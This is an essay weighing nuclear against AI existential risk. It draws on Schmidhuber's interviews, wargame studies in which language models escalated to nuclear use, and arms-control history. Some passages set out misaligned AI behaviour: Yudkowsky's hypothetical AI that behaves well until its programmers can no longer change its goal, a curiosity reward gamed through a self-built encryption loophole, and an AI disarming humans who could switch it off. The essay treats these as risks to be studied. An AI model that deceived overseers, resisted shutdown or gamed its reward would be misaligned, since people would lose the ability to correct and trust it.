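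A cyberattack could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack even if the attacker isn't targeting nuclear weapons. The Pentagon plans to connect the command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy that broke into the shared network to disrupt conventional operations could appear to be disabling the nuclear arsenal, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to follow. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which came out of the Vatican meeting, calls on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command and to give leaders more time to decide. The extra time would also help if the problem were a software fault rather than an attack.

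### A strike to stop a rival's AI

AI could also cause a nuclear war without being part of any weapon or command system. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, consider a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence. Superintelligence might let the rival dominate everyone else permanently, so the state has a reason to sabotage the project first. It could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

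Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat could keep the peace, because if every state expects sabotage, none will risk racing ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed.

The comparison is weakest on visibility. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but progress in AI happens inside software, and a government could badly misjudge how close a rival is to a breakthrough. It might bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country because of a breakthrough that never happened. Schmidhuber expects an AI race to balance itself, but in this case fear of losing the race would start the war.

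### How AI could lower the risk

AI may also make nuclear war less likely. A warning system that recognised a flock of birds or a reflection off clouds would prevent some false alarms, which would reduce the risk if officers stayed sceptical of the remaining alarms. A participant in the Vatican meeting wrote for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that one of the meeting's main themes was AI's potential to help prevent nuclear war by supporting human decisions.

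AI could also help verify arms control agreements by searching satellite images for undeclared missiles. States are more willing to limit their weapons if they can check that others are doing the same. But software that can count a rival's mobile launchers for a treaty may also be able to locate them for an attack. Slow, occasional counts would be enough for verification, whereas an attacker needs to know where every launcher is at one moment. An agreement could therefore, in principle, allow occasional counts but restrict locating all the launchers at once.

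### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models. Each simulation had eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began calmly and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The models tested are now outdated, and real governments are not all run by the same model.

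Newer models did not behave more peacefully in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

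The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances that reached each level, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. In one, Gemini chose all-out war. Payne attributes the other two, both GPT-5.2's, to the accident rule, which turned already extreme moves into full-scale war. Some of the paper's footnotes, however, describe them as choices. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

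Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with one. A test without a deadline would have made it look cautious, which is a concern for any model that officials might consult while missiles are incoming.

These results are little evidence of how likely a real war is. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story around them. The games rewarded winning territory, no real people died, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. The models also acted as heads of state, a role no government has given them. The study is better evidence of the advice these models might give. A leader who asked one for options in a crisis might get a list that included no concessions.

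### Human control and the end of arms limits

Several nuclear states have promised that people will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Russia and the United States restated their own versions in reports for a 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

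None of these promises is a binding treaty between the nuclear powers, which have held no sustained talks on what the promises mean in practice. Kimball considers them necessary but too weak, because a president might personally approve a launch after AI had filtered the warnings, judged them genuine and drawn up the target list. He wants AI used in early warning to be physically disconnected from launch systems, and he wants a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

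On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. At the time, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which have now passed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Donald Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the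 two sides worked out a replacement, and no negotiations are under way.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Lewis, in *The 700 Club* (2026), suggests that all three countries pledge to stay at or below the old limit of 700 missiles and bombers. All three are already under it, and satellites could check most of what matters. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them, but it would allow more time for talks.

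### Which danger gets the blame

If AI makes nuclear war more likely, the two dangers cannot be compared as separate probabilities. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war is *p* without AI and *kp* with it. AI then adds a risk of (*k* − 1)*p*, which counts toward both dangers because it depends on both nuclear weapons and AI.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 per cent and *k* is 2, so AI adds another 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that AI has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing an equal disaster with no nuclear weapons involved. All of these numbers are invented. The ranking depends on where one counts the shared 0.5 per cent:

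| Shared risk counted under | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons only | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| AI only | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Both | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The total risk is about 1.2 per cent a year in every row, but AI ranks as the larger threat in the second. The third row's figures add up to 1.7 per cent because they count the shared risk twice. The shared risk is added to both sides, so it cancels out and the ranking is the same as if AI had no effect on nuclear war. If AI made nuclear war less likely, *k* would be below 1, and someone would have to decide which danger to credit with the reduction.

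It is more useful to ask how much a given policy would reduce the total risk. Schmidhuber could make a good argument here, though he does not make it in the interviews. A policy that halved the chance of nuclear war from every cause would halve the shared risk too. Fewer warheads would also mean fewer burning cities and less soot, whether the war began with a border dispute or a faulty AI warning.

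Deep cuts to nuclear arsenals could make the remaining weapons easier to destroy in a first strike. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 35 per cent chance of destroying all of ten launchers, but a 59 per cent chance of destroying all of five. States would therefore need to keep the weapons that are hardest to find. Even complete nuclear disarmament would not reduce the 0.2 per cent risk from AI alone.

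## Why Schmidhuber expects advanced AI to turn out well

Schmidhuber's ranking of nuclear weapons above AI as a long-run threat depends on his belief that AI far smarter than people will not harm them. He has given several reasons for this belief in interviews. Some apply while people still build, buy and run the machines, and others apply once the machines look after themselves.

### What customers pay for

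Schmidhuber told 田 of Jazzyear in 2024 that AI was already making human lives "longer and healthier and easier" and would soon do more. People buy products that help them, so companies have a reason to build helpful AI. In the June 2023 interview that Voicerank summarises, he called this "a tremendous bias towards good AI".

Companies do have a commercial incentive to make AI safe, since a household robot that injured its owners would sell badly and its maker would hurry to fix it. But customers judge the product they are buying and cannot easily tell how a more powerful version would behave. Competition also rewards speed, so a company that spends an extra year on safety tests may lose the market to one that skips them.

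In a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines programmers building an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by making people happy. As it gets stronger, it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers forbid drugs. When it is stronger still, it works out that they would change its goal if they knew its plans, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Customers would have been satisfied almost to the end. Yudkowsky doesn't present this as the most likely outcome, but it illustrates why good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about how a strong one will behave.

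Schmidhuber's advice for making AIs safe is to bring them up well. He told 田 that refusing to build advanced AI because it leaves no room for error is like having no more children because one might become a serial killer. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he conceded that parents cannot prove that a child smarter than they are will always do the right thing. He added that engineers can at least trace what went wrong inside a neural network, whereas people often lie about their reasons.

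Tracing a fault is useful after a car crash, but not after a mistake that nobody survives. Software also differs from children because companies can copy it. In a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber imagined teaching a robot to assemble a smartphone, then stopping its learning and selling a million copies. Any flaw in the robot's training would affect every copy.

Schmidhuber's own forecast also implies that the protection customers provide is temporary. He expects societies of machines that mine their own materials, repair one another and build more of their kind, and such machines could do without a market. He told 田 that there would be "enormous commercial pressure" to create them, because their owners would become very rich. Building them may take a while. In July 2026, according to StationLM, he guessed that walking robots had improved by perhaps a factor of three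 in 25 years, while computing gets ten times cheaper every five years.

### Rivals that check one another

Schmidhuber told Forbes that he expects people who misuse a new technology to find their opponents using it against them. He expects AIs to restrain one another in a similar way. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that trillions of different AIs would compete, with none in control, and Metacast lists "the unrealism of a monolithic super intelligence" among the topics of its interview with him. In July 2026 he added that cheap computing will let even poor people own AIs that run on small home computers. A criminal's AI would then face the AIs that other people own.

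Having the same tools helps defenders only if defence is about as easy as attack. Someone who releases an engineered disease has to succeed only once, while defenders have to detect the disease, develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Defence may be easier in computer security, where a program's owner can use AI to find and fix its weaknesses before releasing it. But a single kind of weapon that favours the attacker could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told the New York Times he could not easily see how to stop bad actors from misusing AI.

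Rivalry also requires that nobody gets too far ahead, but Schmidhuber has predicted very fast progress. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely a roughly human-level AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours or days. "High for the next few decades," he replied in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. A reader commented that this was hard to reconcile with his disbelief in a single dominant AI.

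The reader had a point. If AIs double their abilities every year, one with a week's lead is about 1 per cent ahead of its nearest rival. If their abilities double every day, the same lead makes it 2⁷, or 128, times as capable. A contributor to *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that starting with many AIs would stop one from taking over later, and thinks it would make alignment much harder.

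A stable balance would protect the AIs from each other, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly during the Cold War, but millions died in Korea, Vietnam and other countries where they backed opposing sides. Schmidhuber said in the July 2026 interview that altruism grows out of self-interest, because robots that need each other for a task learn to help a partner in trouble. By that reasoning, AIs would help people for as long as the AIs needed them.

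### No guarantee of friendly goals

The 2011 interviewer also asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before building general AI. Schmidhuber replied, quoting one of his papers, that all attempts to ensure that there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed".

His reason comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design he published in 2003 for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would serve its goal better. Users can give it any goal. Schmidhuber argued that once somebody publishes a practical version, many users will give it many different goals, often in conflict with those of humans. He expected physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals help AIs multiply. When it comes to which values are good, he said, "The survivors will define this in hindsight".

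This answer is hard to reconcile with his later confidence in the market. Customers favour AIs that please them, but a contest for resources favours AIs that are good at acquiring them. The same AIs will win both customers and resources only while people control most of the resources. Schmidhuber has not explained why the friendly AIs would keep winning after that.

Schmidhuber put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at "Low for the next few months", which may have been a joke. Asked how AI compared with other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology, he guessed that AI risks were "less predictable", without saying which were larger. Unpredictability is a poor basis for calling the risk small. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent should act as if it were about 10 per cent.

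### Curiosity as a reward

Schmidhuber also expects advanced AIs to be scientists, and he has worked since 1990 on how to make machines curious. In his systems, one neural network, the world model, predicts what will happen next, and another, the controller, chooses what to do. A controller usually earns reward for completing a task, such as reaching a charging station. Schmidhuber makes it curious by also rewarding it for finding data that the world model can learn from.

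At first Schmidhuber rewarded the controller whenever the world model made a mistake. But such a controller could spend forever watching television static, which nobody can learn to predict. He later rewarded improvement instead. Good predictions make data shorter to store, because the system has to record only what it failed to predict. The reward for learning can therefore be written as

*r* = *L*(old model) − *L*(new model)

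where *L* is the number of bits needed to store everything the system has observed so far.

If a discovery cuts the record from 1,000 bits to 400, the reward is 600. Once the system has nothing more to learn from the same data, the reward is zero. Static still needs 1,000 bits however long the system studies it, so its reward is also zero. Schmidhuber describes the history of science in these terms. Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which made long tables of their positions far easier to compress, and Newton's law of gravity covered falling objects as well.

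Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs would be "super interested in us and their origins", because living things and civilisations contain much to discover. But he accepts that the formula also implies their interest will end. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the long run he expects "protection through lack of interest" instead.

People might remain interesting to an AI for a long time, since they keep producing new music, jokes and quarrels. But an AI could learn much of this from recordings, and Schmidhuber expects other AIs to become more interesting than humans. Curiosity can also lead to cruelty. He told The Hindu that parents punish children who burn ants with a lens. Those children are curious about ants, but it takes punishment to stop them from harming the ants.

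Yudkowsky objects that a curious AI could satisfy its curiosity without studying nature. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber proposed giving AI the goal of compressing data better, because this goal would motivate both science and art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could do better at this goal by building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

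Suppose the hidden message is a million 1s. Until the key appears, the encrypted version looks random and takes a million bits to store. Then the AI can replace it with the key and a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. This earns it almost a million bits of reward, and it can start again with a new key. No living thing would be likely to provide as much reward, so the AI would have no use for people.

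An AI could still learn from a device it built itself if the device chose each key at random and kept it hidden, because the AI couldn't compress the message until the key appeared. A designer could forbid encryption, but Yudkowsky thinks a system that considers more options than its designer will find another loophole. His example applies most directly to an AI whose only goal is to satisfy its curiosity. Schmidhuber's robots also have tasks to complete and pain signals to avoid, so how they treated people would depend on those goals as well, and curiosity alone wouldn't guarantee that they treated people well.

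### Ants, frogs and sunlight

Schmidhuber told the consulting firm BCG in 2017 that most beings are mainly interested in their own kind, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs are in other frogs. He expected superintelligent AIs to be mainly interested in each other too. People are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and he said that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

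Schmidhuber also expects AIs to leave Earth for places with more energy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the rest of the solar system receives two billion times as much solar energy as Earth, and he told The Hindu that AIs would "emigrate and be far away from humans".

Builders have nothing against ants, but they destroy nests when they dig foundations. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live in the gaps between buildings. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, so they are more like the large animals that people have driven out by taking their land. Schmidhuber admitted to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. Humans might also be able to switch an AI off or build a rival to it, which ants can't do to people, so even an AI with no interest in humans could have a reason to disarm them.

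The journey into space would have to start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are. Yudkowsky argues in his talk that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, just as travellers to Toronto and Tokyo both start by going to the airport. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, Schmidhuber said that robots get hungry too and have to secure their battery supply. He told The Hindu that you should fear beings who want the same things as you and have to fight you for them. By that test, people should be wary of AIs as long as both need Earth's electricity.

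His argument is stronger once the AIs have settled in space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so they would give up very little by leaving it alone. But they would have to care about people at least slightly, because otherwise they would have no reason to give up even that much.

People might be safe early on because AIs are curious about them, and later because the AIs have moved far from Earth. In between, the AIs could have learned all they wanted to know about humans but still need the planet. Schmidhuber gives no reason to expect that period to be short or safe.

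### The case against a pause

In 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month AI pause. Schmidhuber predicted in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, an opinion piece for Swissinfo, that companies and governments would ignore it. He objected to the letter's repeated use of "we", writing that "there is no 'we' that everyone can identify with", because people disagree about what is good. Governments disagree too, he argued, and each great power will say that if it stops, a rival will carry on, perhaps in secret. He also thought a moratorium would hurt Switzerland's competitiveness. He was then chief scientist of a Swiss AI company, though he had previously signed letters warning about AI weapons.

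Nuclear arms control is evidence against the claim that rivals need a shared "we". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little, but they limited their long-range missiles in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of shorter-range missiles, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under inspection. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 weapons in 1986 to about 12,000. Each government wanted to survive and save money, and that was enough to make a deal, though the main limits have since lapsed.

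Other parts of the history support Schmidhuber. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A pause on AI would resemble that failed attempt more than the later treaties, because it would have to stop a technology before rivals had built it. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

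The missile treaties had inspections or satellite monitoring to catch cheats, and the biological treaty had no system of inspection. A made-up example shows why this matters. Say a country values a joint pause at 6, an open race at 2, and racing secretly while its rival pauses at 10. If the rival discovers the cheating, the open race resumes. With a chance *q* of discovery, cheating is worth

10(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 10 − 8*q*

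which is less than 6 when *q* is above one half. So neither country has to trust the other, provided that each is likely enough to catch the other cheating. Inspectors could probably find the enormous data centres that train the largest AI models, but they would struggle to detect a clever new algorithm. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on research.

Even if a pause is impossible, that does not make AI safe. A dangerous technology that nobody can stop is worse than one governments can control. The same pessimism would apply to hydrogen bombs, since reducing their numbers depends largely on agreements between the same great powers.

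### Humanity as a stepping stone

In the July 2026 interview, the host Alex Kantrowitz read out an old statement by Schmidhuber that people who stay human "for nostalgic reasons" will not be major decision-makers or help shape the world. Schmidhuber said his opinion had not changed. He described people copying their minds into computers, where they could have a million eyes and far larger brains, and would soon stop resembling humans. Those who declined would "remain irrelevant". He had little interest in copying his own mind, because much greater minds would appear anyway.

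This prospect doesn't trouble him. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation," he says in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, but people can still find beauty in being part of a grander process. He told Deutsche Telekom that AI would take the universe to a higher level of complexity, and gave this as a reason not to worry. According to the Voicerank notes, he sees humankind as a possible "stepping stone" to machine life. His calm therefore comes partly from his values, so someone could accept all his predictions and still be horrified by them.

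An existential catastrophe is usually defined as extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Whether the future Schmidhuber expects would count as one depends on what "humanity" means. If it means human beings, the answer is probably yes, even if everyone lives a long and comfortable life, because people would have permanently lost control of their future to beings with little interest in them.

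The answer can be no if humanity includes the minds it creates. Toby Ord, who estimates that AI poses a far greater existential risk than nuclear war, counts any new moral agents that people create as part of humanity in *The Precipice*. Parents don't usually think it a disaster when their children outlive them and do greater things. On this view, Schmidhuber's future could be a great success, provided that the machines' lives are worth living and that they don't destroy the people who made them.

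Schmidhuber thinks machines already have feelings, because in his view a robot feels pain if it receives negative signals and learns to avoid them. Kantrowitz objected that a robot might do this without feeling anything, and Schmidhuber replied that no objective test could distinguish its emotions from those of a biological brain. If he is wrong, machines could fill the galaxy without being able to enjoy anything.

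His ranking of nuclear weapons above AI also depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. He told TelecomTV that the expansion into space would begin this century. If humans permanently losing control counts as an existential catastrophe, he is predicting one from AI and treating it as close to inevitable, while he describes nuclear war only as a possibility.
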